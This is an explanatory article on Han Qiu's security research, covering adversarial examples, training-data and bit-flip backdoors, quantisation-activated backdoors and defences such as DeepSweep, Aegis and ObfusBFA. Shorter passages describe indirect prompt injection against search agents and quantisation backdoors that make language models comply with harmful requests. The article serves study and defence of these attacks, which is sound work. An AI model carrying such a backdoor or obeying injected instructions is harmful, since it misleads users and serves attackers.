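# Han Qiu's research on language model security and backdoor attacks

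## Who Han Qiu is and what his research tests

Han Qiu (邱寒) is a computer security researcher at Tsinghua University's Institute for Network Sciences and Cyberspace in Beijing. He and his co-authors study how neural networks fail under attack. An attacker may alter a photograph slightly so that a network misclassifies it, add bad examples to its training data, change numbers in the computer's memory, or put a misleading web page where a language model will find it. Some of their papers present such attacks, and others test defences. By 2025 most of his new work dealt with language models.

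DBLP, the main computer science publication database, lists the Tsinghua researcher as *Han Qiu 0001* to distinguish him from sixteen others with the same name. One of them is at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where the Tsinghua researcher's most frequent co-author also works. Lists that go by name alone mix up their papers. ML Anthology's *Qiu, Han* page, for example, includes a 2026 paper on image compression, written with his usual co-authors, and a 2026 paper on video reasoning, written with none of them, which is probably by someone else. Another Han Qiu, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, worked on the coding experiment described in *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024).

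### From encryption to language models

Qiu took a bachelor's degree in communication engineering at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and a master's at Eurecom, an engineering school in the south of France. He then did a doctorate under Gérard Memmi at Télécom ParisTech (now Télécom Paris). He defended his thesis on 20 October 2017, according to its title page, though DBLP dates the degree to 2015. He stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher until 2019, spent 2020 and 2021 as a research engineer at LINCS, a networking laboratory in Paris, and then moved to Tsinghua, where he was an assistant professor as of 2024.

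Qiu's (2017) thesis, *An Efficient Data Protection Architecture Based on Fragmentation and Encryption*, is about protecting photographs and documents that people keep on servers they have no good reason to trust, not about neural networks. His method splits each file before it leaves the user's machine. A mathematical transform separates a small private fragment, which holds most of what someone would need to make sense of the file, from a public fragment that is of little use without it. The private fragment stays on the local device and the public one goes to the cloud, each with a different level of protection. Because a graphics processor does the heavy arithmetic, the method runs about as fast as encrypting the whole file, or faster. Qiu built it first for bitmap images and then for files of any format, and tested the later version on text and video.

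In his thesis, Qiu specified what the attacker could do: a "curious" or "malicious" program sits on at least one cloud server and sees all the data there, while the user's own computer is clean. Security researchers call such a statement a threat model. This habit matters for all his later work, because a result holds only within its threat model, and a reader who skips that part of a paper can easily mistake a narrow finding for a broad one.

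Qiu turned to neural networks in 2020. Four of the seven preprints that DBLP lists for that year are about defending image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category. His thesis had used wavelets, which separate a signal into coarse and fine detail, to split files. Zheng, Qiu and colleagues applied them to tampered images in *Resisting Adversarial Examples via Wavelet Extension and Denoising* (2020). Papers on backdoors and on attacks against a model's memory followed. The first paper focused on large language models, *The Earth is Flat because...* by Xu, Lin and colleagues, appeared in December 2023 and tests whether a persuasive conversation can get a model to accept misinformation. Of the 21 preprints DBLP had for 2025 by mid-November, 16 concern language models or related models that also take in images or sound. He has also continued other work, including research on image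 compression and computing aboard satellites.

### Whose work it is

Qiu did almost all of this research with others. DBLP lists 23 of his research papers at conferences in 2024 and 2025, and he is first author of none of them. In computer science, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, often a student, and the last author is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. Qiu is last author on eight of the 23, including six of the seven on large language models. Tianwei Zhang of Nanyang Technological University co-wrote 19 and is last author on a different eight, including the only two about backdoors. The language model work therefore seems to come from Qiu's own group at Tsinghua, while he seems to have joined the recent backdoor work rather than led it.

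That inference is uncertain, because author order can change between versions of a paper. Qiu was fourth of ten authors when *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* first came out in December 2024, but he is last in the conference version. Jianshuo Dong, a doctoral student at the institute since 2023 who names Qiu as his advisor, is first author of both versions. Dong also led *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023), on an attack that changes a model's weights in memory, and *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests search agents, language models that search the web and write their answers from the results. Several other papers have Rongwu Xu or Qingjie Zhang as first author, so credit for each finding belongs to the team that made it.

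The joint papers are also the only evidence of what Qiu thinks about the risks of AI, and they contain little. He describes his field as the security of computing systems, and his main current subject as attacks on deep learning and defences against them. *SafeSearch* closes with the hope that developers of agents will "prioritize safety alongside performance", which he shares with all his co-authors and most people who publish in this area. It doesn't show how large he thinks the danger is or which dangers worry him most.

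### How the attacks work

Suppose a small network has to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs in colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Each picture is represented by 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, for the red, green and blue in every pixel. The network combines these with another set of numbers, its weights, to produce a score. A score above zero means "stop", and one below zero means "speed limit". To set the weights, a training program feeds in thousands of labelled pictures, measures how wrong each answer is, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody writes a rule that stop signs are octagons, and the weights come to reflect whatever regularity in the training pictures reduced the error, whether or not a person would have chosen it.

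Suppose a picture of a stop sign has a score of 0.5. In the simplest kind of network, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so an attacker who knows the weights also knows which way to move each value to lower the score. Suppose the weights average 0.01 in size and the attacker moves each of the 3,072 values by 0.02, about five steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The score drops by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.02, or roughly 0.61, to about −0.11. The network now classifies the picture as a speed limit sign, though a person would hardly notice the change. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. It works because thousands of small changes add up to a large change in the score. Networks in real use have many layers and their scores are not simple sums, but for very small changes to one picture they often behave as if they were.

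This was a white-box attack, meaning the attacker needed the network's weights. The attack is harder for someone who can only submit pictures and see the answers, though adversarial examples built on one network sometimes work on another.

Suppose the owner responds by blurring every picture before it reaches the network. The blur may remove the attacker's fine pattern of changes, so the defence appears to work. But an attacker who knows about the blur can account for it and look for changes that survive it, which is called an adaptive attack. Much of the disagreement about defences is over whether anyone has tried one, since attackers who don't know about a defence are easier to stop.

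A backdoor requires a different kind of access, because the attacker has to tamper with the model before its owner uses it. The simplest way is through the training data. For example, some of the training pictures might show stop signs with a small yellow square in the corner, labeled "speed limit". Training reduces the network's error on these pictures as it does on all the others, so the finished network reads ordinary signs correctly but answers "speed limit" when the yellow square, called the trigger, is present.

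The owner tests the network on 1,000 new pictures and it gets 950 right, so its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs it handles correctly, is 95%. A network without a backdoor might score the same. None of the 1,000 pictures has a yellow square, so the test never triggers the second rule. The attacker instead adds the square to 1,000 pictures of stop signs and counts how many the network labels "speed limit". If it mislabels 990 this way, the attack success rate (ASR) is 99%. The two percentages come from different pictures, and a high value of one doesn't limit the other.

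More ordinary test pictures would not help the owner, who would have to guess the trigger. Even a three-by-three patch of black or white pixels allows 512 patterns in 900 positions, or about 460,000 combinations, and triggers can also use colours, larger patches, or no patch. Defenders mostly avoid searching through possible triggers. In *DeepSweep* (2021), for instance, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues tried to disable backdoors with altered copies of images.

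An attacker can also tamper with a model's weights after training. A bit-flip attack does this by changing individual bits of the weights in memory. *Aegis* (2023), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, defends against such attacks.

The same terms apply loosely to language models, where the input is text and the trigger can be a phrase. Success is harder to define. With road signs, researchers calculate the ASR by comparing labels, but a person or a second model has to decide whether a paragraph of advice is harmful, and two teams with different judges can get different rates from the same answers. An attacker can also target a search agent by publishing a web page, which requires no access to the model, its training data or the user's question. The page may contain false information, or it may contain instructions that the agent takes for commands, an attack researchers call indirect prompt injection.

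### What each kind of test can establish

Qiu's papers rest on different sorts of evidence, and a figure such as "99%" can mean very different things in them.

*DeepSweep* and *Aegis* test defences. The usual benchmark runs a fixed list of attacks against a model with and without the defence, then measures how far the attack success rate and clean accuracy fall. If the attack success rate drops from 99% to 5%, the defence stops those attacks on that model at those settings. Attacks missing from the list might still get through, and adaptive attacks are the most likely to. A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one, because a single attack that beats the defence proves it can be broken.

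In the backdoor studies, as in other demonstrations of attacks, one working example is enough to show that attacks of that type are possible under the stated threat model. A backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) measures how reliably its trigger works once the backdoor is in place. Even an ASR of 99% isn't a measure of risk, because it doesn't account for how many of the models people download carry a backdoor or whether a real attacker could get the access that the researchers gave themselves.

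Researchers can test search agents in a sandbox, a controlled setting where they choose what the agent encounters. Dong, Guo and colleagues generated 300 test cases for *SafeSearch*, across five types of risk that include misinformation and indirect prompt injection. Tests like these can compare agents under the same conditions without exposing real users to harm. They measure how often an agent goes wrong after it receives a bad search result, but the risk to a user also depends on how often searches return bad results. To use invented figures, if an agent fails on 30% of bad results and one search in 200 returns such a result, about 0.15% of searches end badly. If one search in five returns a bad result, the figure rises to 6%, even though the agent and its sandbox score are the same.

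Only observation of live systems can supply that second number. It covers real pages, real users and whatever safeguards a company has put around its model, so it can show that a problem occurs in practice and roughly how often. It is much less useful for explaining why, because the company may change the model from one week to the next and outsiders rarely see everything that went into an answer. The count also misses harm that nobody notices. A record with few incidents is hard to interpret, since the defences may be working or attackers may simply not have tried yet.

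## Tests of defences for image classifiers

Qiu began research on neural networks by looking for ways to clean up a picture, using little computation, before it reaches the classifier. Such preprocessing appeals to model owners because they can add it to a finished network without retraining it all. The owner might blur each picture, round each pixel's brightness to one of a few levels, or rotate each picture by a small random angle.

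### Preprocessing and the dispute over gradients

A white-box attacker usually builds an adversarial example in small steps, guided by the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change the score.

Preprocessing can make the gradient useless to an attacker in two ways. Suppose the owner of the stop sign network rounds every pixel value to the nearest of eight levels, which lie about 0.143 apart. After a tiny change, a pixel usually still rounds to the same level, so the attacker calculates a slope of zero nearly everywhere. The owner could instead rotate each picture by a random angle. The gradient then differs at every attempt, and a step that helps the attacker at one angle may hurt at the next.

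Neither trick removes the underlying weakness. In the earlier example, the attacker moved all 3,072 values by 0.02 and the score fell by 0.61. With rounding, about 14% of the values (some 430) cross into the next level, and each of those moves by 0.143 instead of 0.02. The score still falls by about 0.61 (430 × 0.143 × 0.01). Rounding interferes with the attacker's calculation of the right direction, but the attacker can recover it by ignoring the rounding when working out the slopes.

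Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this idea in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). One of their techniques, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), applies the real transformation to the picture but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. For random transformations they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws to find changes that work for most of them. With such attacks they broke six published defences completely and a seventh partly, each under the threat model its designers had chosen.

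Qiu, Zeng and colleagues tried to meet that challenge in *An Efficient Preprocessing-Based Approach to Mitigate Advanced Adversarial Attacks*, a journal article published in 2024 from work that goes back to 2020. They analysed what BPDA and EOT depend on, summarised three properties that a good defence should have, and designed a lightweight preprocessing function. BPDA needs an approximation that behaves like the real transformation, and EOT needs random draws similar enough for their average to be useful. A transformation that distorts pictures heavily and unpredictably makes both attacks harder, though the classifier must still be able to recognise the distorted pictures.

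The team designed for attackers who know about preprocessing. But BPDA and EOT are general attack methods, and resisting them is weaker evidence of robustness than resisting an attack written for a particular defence. Several defences that did well at first later failed against attacks aimed at their weakest component.

Randomness has also lost favour as a defence since 2020. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warned that even an enormous number of possible random choices may not make a defence much harder to beat, because changes to an image that work against a moderate number of them often work against the rest. It recommends first fixing the random choice and checking that the attack succeeds. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty and hasn't properly tested the defence. The title of a later paper, *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders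 Evaluators* (2023), adds another objection. If a picture has a 10% chance of fooling a randomised classifier, an attacker who can submit it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

### DeepSweep

In *DeepSweep*, Qiu and colleagues used the same kind of preprocessing to defend against backdoors. They assume the defender has an infected model and some clean images but doesn't know the trigger.

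Preprocessing alone did poorly. The team tested one transformation from earlier work on adversarial examples, which randomly shifts, rotates and rescales a picture. They applied it to a face classifier trained on PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 celebrities. The trigger was a faint watermark across the picture. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 100% to 87%, and clean accuracy fell from 96% to 74%. The backdoor was still in the weights, and the network had not been trained to recognise distorted faces.

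*DeepSweep* therefore changes the model as well as the input. It first searches through 71 image transformations, using three of the team's eight attacks. The search discards any transformation that leaves clean accuracy at 70% or lower on any of the three, then ranks the rest by how much they reduce the ASR. The best six were an optical distortion, three kinds of median filter (which smooth a picture by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood), a random shrink with padding, and the shift-and-rotate transformation.

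Next, the defender applies all six transformations to 10,000 clean pictures and trains the infected model on the results for five passes. This weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's label and prepares the network for distorted pictures. Once the model is in use, a lighter set of three transformations (two of the median filters and the random shift and rotation) disturbs any trigger in an incoming picture.

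On the PubFig watermark attack, the full procedure cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 1%, while clean accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. Each percentage is based on 200 pictures, so 1% means two pictures. Applying all six transformations to incoming pictures gave the same ASR but reduced clean accuracy to 84%.

Four of the eight attacks used a watermark or a coloured square as the trigger, with each tried on both PubFig and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Two were versions of BadNets, an early backdoor attack that puts a white square in the corner of a picture. One made the model give every marked traffic sign the same label, and the other made it assign each marked CIFAR-10 picture to the next class. The last two attacks used triggers based on adversarial perturbations. The attack that was hardest to remove used an invisible trigger and still worked 18%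 of the time after treatment, down from 98.5%.

The team compared *DeepSweep* with five other methods: Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and retrain the model to ignore it; fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network, with and without further training; and two preprocessing methods, FLIP and ShrinkPad-4. Across the eight attacks, *DeepSweep* had the lowest average ASR, about 5%, compared with 95% with no defence. It also reduced average clean accuracy from 91% to 83%.

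That ranking depends a good deal on the choice of attacks. Neural Cleanse averaged 39% mostly because it couldn't handle the two perturbation triggers or the attack with many target labels. On the PubFig watermark attack, it reduced the ASR to 2.5%, not far behind. On the CIFAR-10 square attack, it left a higher ASR than *DeepSweep* (15.5% against 4%) but kept clean accuracy at 91%, while *DeepSweep* reduced it to 78%. A model owner who expects simple triggers might reasonably prefer Neural Cleanse.

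Qiu and colleagues left out triggers that occur naturally in the scene, such as a particular pair of glasses or a green car, because such pictures contain nothing anomalous to remove. They discussed adaptive attacks but did not run any. They thought it "possible but difficult" to make a trigger that survives the transformations, because some of these are random, and also suggested switching between several sets of transformations. Athalye and colleagues had challenged the same argument from randomness two or three years earlier. Without an adaptive test, the 1% figure applies only to attackers who do not take the defence into account.

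### Bit flips and Aegis

Cleaning up the input does not help if the attacker changes the model itself while it is running. To save memory and computation, many deployed networks store each weight as an 8-bit whole number, a reduction in numerical precision called quantisation. In the usual signed format, the leftmost bit counts for −128 and the other seven count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A weight of 5 is stored as 00000101. If the leftmost bit flips, the weight becomes 10000101, which is −128 + 5, or −123, and everything the network computes from it changes too.

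An attacker can cause such flips without permission to write to the model's memory. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program on the same machine accesses some rows of a memory chip so intensively that bits in neighbouring rows change. Flipping each bit takes tens or even hundreds of seconds, so attackers look for the few bits that affect the model most. *Aegis* cites earlier work in which 13 flips among 93 million bits cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. A targeted attack is harder to notice, because it changes the answer only for one chosen picture or for pictures with a trigger.

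Some earlier defences against general sabotage made targeted attacks easier. One restricts weights to −1 or +1 so that no single bit flip can do much damage. When Wang and colleagues tested a backdoor attack called TBT on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 90.4% against a network protected this way, compared with 71.1% against the unprotected network.

Aegis keeps the original weights and adds small classifiers, called exits, at several depths, each of which can classify a partly processed image. For each image, it randomly selects a few exits, usually three, and uses the answer from the first one whose confidence passes a threshold, or from the deepest one selected if none does. Corrupting the final layer therefore doesn't affect images that exit earlier. The selection is random because fixed exits would give attackers new targets. In one network without random selection, more than 75%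 of images left through just three exits.

The defender also trains the extra classifiers on simulated attacks. This involves copying the model, flipping the bits that most affect its answers, and feeding the corrupted intermediate results to the extra classifiers along with normal ones. The classifiers learn to give the right label for both.

Wang and colleagues tested Aegis on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet) and two network designs, ResNet32 and VGG16. The attacks were TBT and ProFlip, which install backdoors, and TA-LBF, which changes the classification of one chosen image. The attacker could flip up to 50 bits, which would take hours. In the adaptive versions of the attacks, the attacker knows exactly how Aegis works and searches for flips that corrupt all the exits, but can't predict Aegis's random choices.

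| ResNet32 trained on | Attack | ASR with no defence | ASR with Aegis | ASR with Aegis, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TBT | 70.7% | 19.9% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | TA-LBF | 100% | 6.3% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ProFlip | 96.9% | 19.8% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | TBT | 95.8% | 10.8% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | TA-LBF | 100% | 16.4% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ProFlip | 89.8% | 19.2% | 25.8% |

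Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in every case, for example from 66.1% to 64.2% on CIFAR-100 with ResNet32. On the small devices the team tested, the protected models ran in about half the time because most images exited the network early.

The adaptive column is the best test of Aegis, and it shows a much weaker defence than the paper's headline claim of a five- to tenfold reduction suggests. The 60.8% is the worst of the 24 main adaptive results. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of ProFlip that flips bits only in the first three layers. It beat the adaptive ProFlip attack in six of the eight combinations of dataset and network, reaching 51.7% at most, but it also lowered the model's clean accuracy by 6 to 28 points, which an owner might notice. The results indicate that Aegis achieves the team's stated aim, which was to make attacks harder rather than to stop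 them.

Random exits are also vulnerable to persistent attackers. If a triggered picture has a 25.8% chance of success on each independent attempt, an attacker who submits it five times has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because the attack will fail on some pictures at nearly every exit, but the success rate per attempt still understates the danger when attackers can easily retry.

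### The 2024 re-test

Saragih, Goel and colleagues re-tested the method in *An Empirical Study of Aegis* (2024), a coursework project at the University of Toronto. They trained each main network on either CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is much easier to classify than anything in the original tests. They then trained the extra classifiers on MNIST and attacked with the non-adaptive version of ProFlip.

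With the full defence, the ASR was between 13.4% and 22.4%, in line with the original results. But the simulated bit flips seemed to add less than expected. When the students replaced them with ordinary data augmentation, such as rotating, blurring and partly erasing the training pictures, the ASR fell to between 10.6% and 12.7%, and was lower for all four networks. They give no ASR for an unprotected network, so their figures don't show how much of the protection came from the random exits.

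Saragih and colleagues also found that pictures weren't spread evenly across the exits. With ResNet32 in particular, most digits left early, because even a shallow classifier can recognise an easy digit with high confidence. An attacker who knows that a model handles simple pictures could therefore concentrate on the early layers, though they didn't test this attack. The uneven spread may be partly due to the settings. Wang and colleagues had tuned the threshold for each dataset to even out the exits, and had warned that a poor choice would send most pictures out early.

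The other weakness is that Aegis can make a network less accurate on altered images, even when no bits are flipped. On rotated, blurred or noisy digits, a ResNet32 first trained on CIFAR-10 got 60.6% right with the simulated-flip training and 70.3% without it, though a ResNet32 trained only on MNIST showed the reverse. The drop was clearer on adversarial examples. When the students changed every pixel by up to a fifth of the brightness range, the MNIST ResNet32 got 36.9% right without Aegis and 10.1% with it, about what guessing would achieve. Aegis was never meant to stop adversarial examples, but installing it could make a network more vulnerable to them. This was a small student project on easy data, so its results are a reason for further testing rather than a refutation.

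### Moving the target bits

*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) defends against bit-flip attacks by repeatedly moving the important bits around in memory, so that a carefully planned attack flips bits at random. Fewer than 0.01% of the bits in a typical system are vulnerable, and random flips elsewhere rarely matter.

ObfusBFA uses padding to move a network's real weights to different addresses without changing its answers. It adds dummy neurons whose weights are all zero, or dummy layers that pass their input through unchanged. It also moves program code by inserting instructions that do nothing. Aegis doesn't protect code, where one flipped bit can turn "jump if equal" into "jump if not equal" and corrupt the calculation for every model that uses the same library. Yan and colleagues tested 154,554 such jumps in a widely used mathematics library and found only 85 where reversing the jump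 reduced accuracy, plus 148 where it caused a crash or a timeout. ObfusBFA needs no retraining or training data, and the owner can generate a new layout every few minutes.

For ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, ObfusBFA reduced the success rate of TBT from 76.8% to 8.1% and that of TA-LBF from 100% to 1.9%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. A third targeted attack, T-BFA, still succeeded 21.4% of the time. Accuracy recovered fully in the tests of attacks on code.

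The adaptive test is less convincing. The attacker knows that padding was added but not where, so it also flips bits up to 11 positions from each original target. The ASR never rose above 22.9%, but one dummy filter in a typical layer of these networks can shift the weights behind it by more than a hundred places, so a window of 11 would usually miss them. The result is also little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who discovers the new layout some other way. Yan and colleagues assume that nobody can do so before the next reshuffle, whereas Wang and colleagues let their attacker see the whole protected model and hid only the random choices it makes for each picture.

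This difference also affects the comparison between Aegis and ObfusBFA. Yan and colleagues list Aegis at 19.9% for TBT and 6.3% for TA-LBF, well behind their own method. Both figures match the 2023 paper exactly, so they probably copied them rather than repeating the tests. The unprotected ResNet32 also had a clean accuracy of 92.8% in the Aegis tests but 84.4% in the newer ones, and the TBT attacker flipped up to 50 bits in the Aegis tests and 147 in the newer ones. These figures therefore can't show whether ObfusBFA is the better defence where the layout stays secret, though it may well be.

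## Demonstrations of backdoors in image, text and multimodal models

Most of the backdoor research Qiu has co-written concerns image classifiers. As of mid-November 2025, none of his papers listed on DBLP with "backdoor" in the title is about large language models. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* and a 2024 paper on repairing compressed networks use only image classifiers. An earlier defence covers text classification and translation as well as images, but its main language model is BERT, which is tiny by current standards. *Backdooring Multimodal Learning* tests networks that answer questions about pictures or transcribe speech from sound and video. The results below for current language models come from other teams, except for a study Qiu co-wrote on accidental contamination of Chinese training data.

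### A backdoor that waits for a bit flip

The attacks that Aegis resists target networks that their owners trained honestly, and often need dozens of bit flips. Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *One-bit Flip is All You Need* that flipping that many bits is hard in practice, because the best memory attack tools can change only one bit in any 4-kilobyte stretch, which holds about 4,000 8-bit weights. They therefore assume an attacker who also controls the training. The attacker could be an employee who trains models for a company, or someone who posts a model on a public site.

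Their training method looks for two networks whose weights differ in as few bits as possible. The attacker releases the first, which behaves normally. The second misclassifies one image that the attacker chose in advance. Suppose a normally trained network scores "stop" 5 points above "speed limit" for that image, and flipping one bit in the last layer reduces the margin by 0.25. The attacker would need more than 20 such flips. If the attacker's training has cut the margin to 0.2, the network still classifies the image correctly, but a single flip changes the answer to "speed limit". Most other images keep wide margins, so the flip rarely changes how they are classified.

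The attacker does not need to alter the chosen picture. The flipped bit activates the behaviour, so a defender has no patch or phrase to look for. Dong calls the result an "unactivated backdoor".

The team repeated the attack for 1,000 pictures on each of four networks, two trained on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, with both 4-bit and 8-bit weights. The two networks in a pair differed by an average of 1.02 to 1.18 bits. The best earlier attack needed about 38 bit flips on an honestly trained 8-bit ResNet-18. The attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99.5%. This is the share of chosen pictures for which training found a suitable pair of networks, and it excludes any failures the attacker would have with a physical memory chip.

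The attack would be hard to detect with ordinary tests. An 8-bit VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 93.6% before the attacker's training, 92.4% when released and 89.0% after the flip. The backdoor detector DF-TND flagged none of the 800 released networks the team tested, which is unsurprising because they did not yet contain any malicious behaviour.

Retraining on 128 clean images helped more, cutting the planned flip's success rate to between 21% and 51%, depending on the network. But the networks remained fragile. An existing attack that started from the retrained weights needed about five flips on the 8-bit ResNet-18 instead of 38.

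The attack is also narrow, since flipping one bit makes the model misclassify only one picture. When Dong and colleagues targeted four pictures at once, they needed six flips on average, and clean accuracy fell to 76%.

### A backdoor that compression activates

Quantisation can also activate a backdoor. An attacker who controls training can produce a network that behaves well with its original 32-bit weights but badly once the victim rounds them to 8 or 4 bits, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's machine.

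The weakness comes from small rounding errors. Suppose a layer adds up 1,000 weights and rounding changes each by 0.04. In an ordinary network, about as many weights are rounded up as down, so the total typically changes by about 1.3 (0.04 × √1,000). If the attacker has arranged the weights so that all the errors are in the same direction, the total changes by 40.

In image classifiers, the compressed network still needs a trigger in the picture to activate the backdoor, while the original network doesn't respond to the trigger. Anyone who tests a downloaded network only before compressing it can therefore miss the backdoor. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) also notes that most methods can't detect these backdoors before compression.

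Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*, first compared the neurons that matter most and least to such a backdoor. After quantisation, the outputs (or activations) of the backdoor neurons shifted noticeably, most on pictures with the trigger but also on clean ones, so a defender can correct the shift without knowing the trigger.

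The repair uses the original network as a reference, since its backdoor is dormant. The method feeds the same inputs to a layer in both versions, adjusts the compressed layer until its outputs match the original's, and moves on to the next layer. It needs a small set of clean pictures (5% in the tests) and no labels.

A second step slightly shifts each layer's inputs toward averages that the network stored during training. Those averages partly reflect the triggered pictures in the training data. Most of the reduction in ASR comes from the first step, which alone cut the ASR of PQBackdoor, the most advanced of the three attacks tested, to 2.2% on CIFAR-10. The two steps together cut it to 1.6%, with much less variation between runs.

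| ResNet-18, 8-bit weights | Attack | ASR before repair | ASR after repair | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CompArtifact | 99.9% | 0.6% | 88.6% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Qu-ANTI-zation | 99.2% | 0.9% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | PQBackdoor | 99.1% | 1.6% | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CompArtifact | 99.8% | 0.5% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Qu-ANTI-zation | 99.3% | 2.1% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
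| Tiny-ImageNet | PQBackdoor | 96.8% | 0.7% | 55.9% | 58.2% |

The results with 4-bit weights were just as good. Clean accuracy rose in all 12 combinations, probably because the repair also undoes some ordinary rounding damage.

How much the method improves on older defences depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights, retraining on clean pictures cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.7% for CompArtifact and 3.1% for Qu-ANTI-zation, but left it at 99% for PQBackdoor. Li and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call all the older defences ineffective against PQBackdoor on Tiny-ImageNet. Fine-pruning cut the ASR there to 0.1%, though it also reduced clean accuracy from 56% to 44%.

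The team also tested an adaptive attack, training a network to keep its layer outputs similar before and after compression so that the repair would have little to correct. The attack success rate still fell from 99.6% to 1.7%. This result comes from a single attack on CIFAR-10, which the team designed itself.

Other teams have since shown that language models have the same problem. In these attacks, quantising the model is enough to make it comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or insert a brand name into its answers, so the user's prompt doesn't need a trigger.

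Seo, Park and Park (2026) present a defence for language models in *ReQOR* but leave the 2024 repair out of their main comparison. They describe the repair as designed for image networks, which process each input once, whereas a language model generates text piece by piece and its errors can build up. It is therefore still unclear whether the 2024 repair would work on a language model.

ReQOR uses a similar principle. It compares each part of the compressed model with the original on the same inputs, finds the main directions in which the outputs differ, and adds a correction along them. This takes 50 ordinary prompts and no further training. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, one attack made the compressed version comply with 82% of harmful requests, and ReQOR cut this to zero. Its worst result in the main tests on four models was on an even smaller Qwen model, where it reduced the rate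 of needless refusals caused by one attack only from 40% to 11%.

The full correction increased the models' average memory use from 2.8 to 4.9 gibibytes, but a reduced version that added only about 3% worked nearly as well in most tests. Seo and colleagues did not test the correction against attackers who design around it, so the evidence for ReQOR is weaker in this respect than the evidence for the 2024 repair.

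### Finding poisoned text through its influence

A defender who has the training data can also search it for poisoned examples. *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this by measuring how training examples affect one another.

Suppose an attacker adds a nonsense word to some film reviews in a training set and labels them all positive. If the owner leaves out one ordinary negative review and retrains the network, its predictions for the other reviews hardly change, because it can learn the same patterns from thousands of them. But the network learns to associate the nonsense word with "positive" only from the poisoned reviews, so leaving out one of them weakens its predictions for the rest more noticeably, which exposes them as a group.

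Retraining once for every example would take far too long, so the team uses an approximation called an influence function:

influence of A on B = −∇F(B)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(A)

Here ∇L(A) describes how training on example A shifts the weights. The Hessian matrix H describes how strongly the training data as a whole resist such a shift, and ∇F(B) describes how the network's score for B's label changes with the weights. For text, the team calculates A's influence on each word of B and keeps the largest value, since a single word may be the trigger.

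The results form a graph in which each example is a point and each line between two points is weighted by the average of their influence on each other. The defender looks for the group of points with the highest average influence, removes it and retrains. Finding the best group exactly is intractable, so Sun and colleagues use two approximate searches. The better one repeatedly merges small groups into larger ones.

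They poisoned 10% of the examples in SST-2, a set of film review sentences. When the trigger was a nonsense word, the defence cut the attack success rate from 98.6% to 4.5%, compared with 7.9% for the best other method. The gap was much wider when the trigger was a particular sentence structure, which leaves no odd word to find. The defence cut the rate from 97.7% to 14.6%, while the best other method cut it only to 77.3%.

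Images were harder to defend. When 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned with triggers that varied from image to image, the attack success rate fell only from 93% to 57%.

Sun and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the number of poisoned examples, which a real defender would not. They suggest estimating it by trial on separate data when it is unknown. The search time grows with the cube of the number of examples, so doubling the training set multiplies it by eight. An attacker could also try to weaken the links between poisoned examples by varying the trigger. The closest test to this put up to three trigger words in each sentence instead of one, and the ASR after the defence rose from 4.5% to 12.6%.

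### Models that take several kinds of input

In *Backdooring Multimodal Learning* (2024), Han, Wu and colleagues asked how few poisoned examples an attacker needs when a network combines two kinds of input. They assume the attacker is a company that supplies training data and can alter examples but doesn't control the training.

Han and colleagues estimate, early in training, how much each poisoned example would contribute to the backdoor and keep the most useful ones, whereas most earlier attacks poison examples at random. They also consider whether to put a trigger in one kind of input or in both.

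Their first task was answering questions about pictures, with about 443,000 training examples. The triggers were a blue square in the picture and the word "Consider" at the start of the question, and the attacker's target answer was "Wallet". They report an attack success rate above 96% with 22 poisoned examples. In the main results, the smallest share of poisoned examples was 0.006%, or about 27. At that share, the method reached 94% on a network called BUTD, compared with 88% for random selection.

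That network was unusually easy to attack. With random selection, poisoning 0.01% of the data had no effect on two of the other four networks, though the attack worked almost every time at 0.1%. When the attacker could see only a fifth of the data, the six-point advantage of careful selection on BUTD shrank to less than one point.

The second task was transcribing speech from sound and video of the speaker's lips. With 23 clips poisoned, or 0.05% of the data, the method reached 93%. The paper reports 91% for random selection in one table and 88% in another, so the gain was between two and five points.

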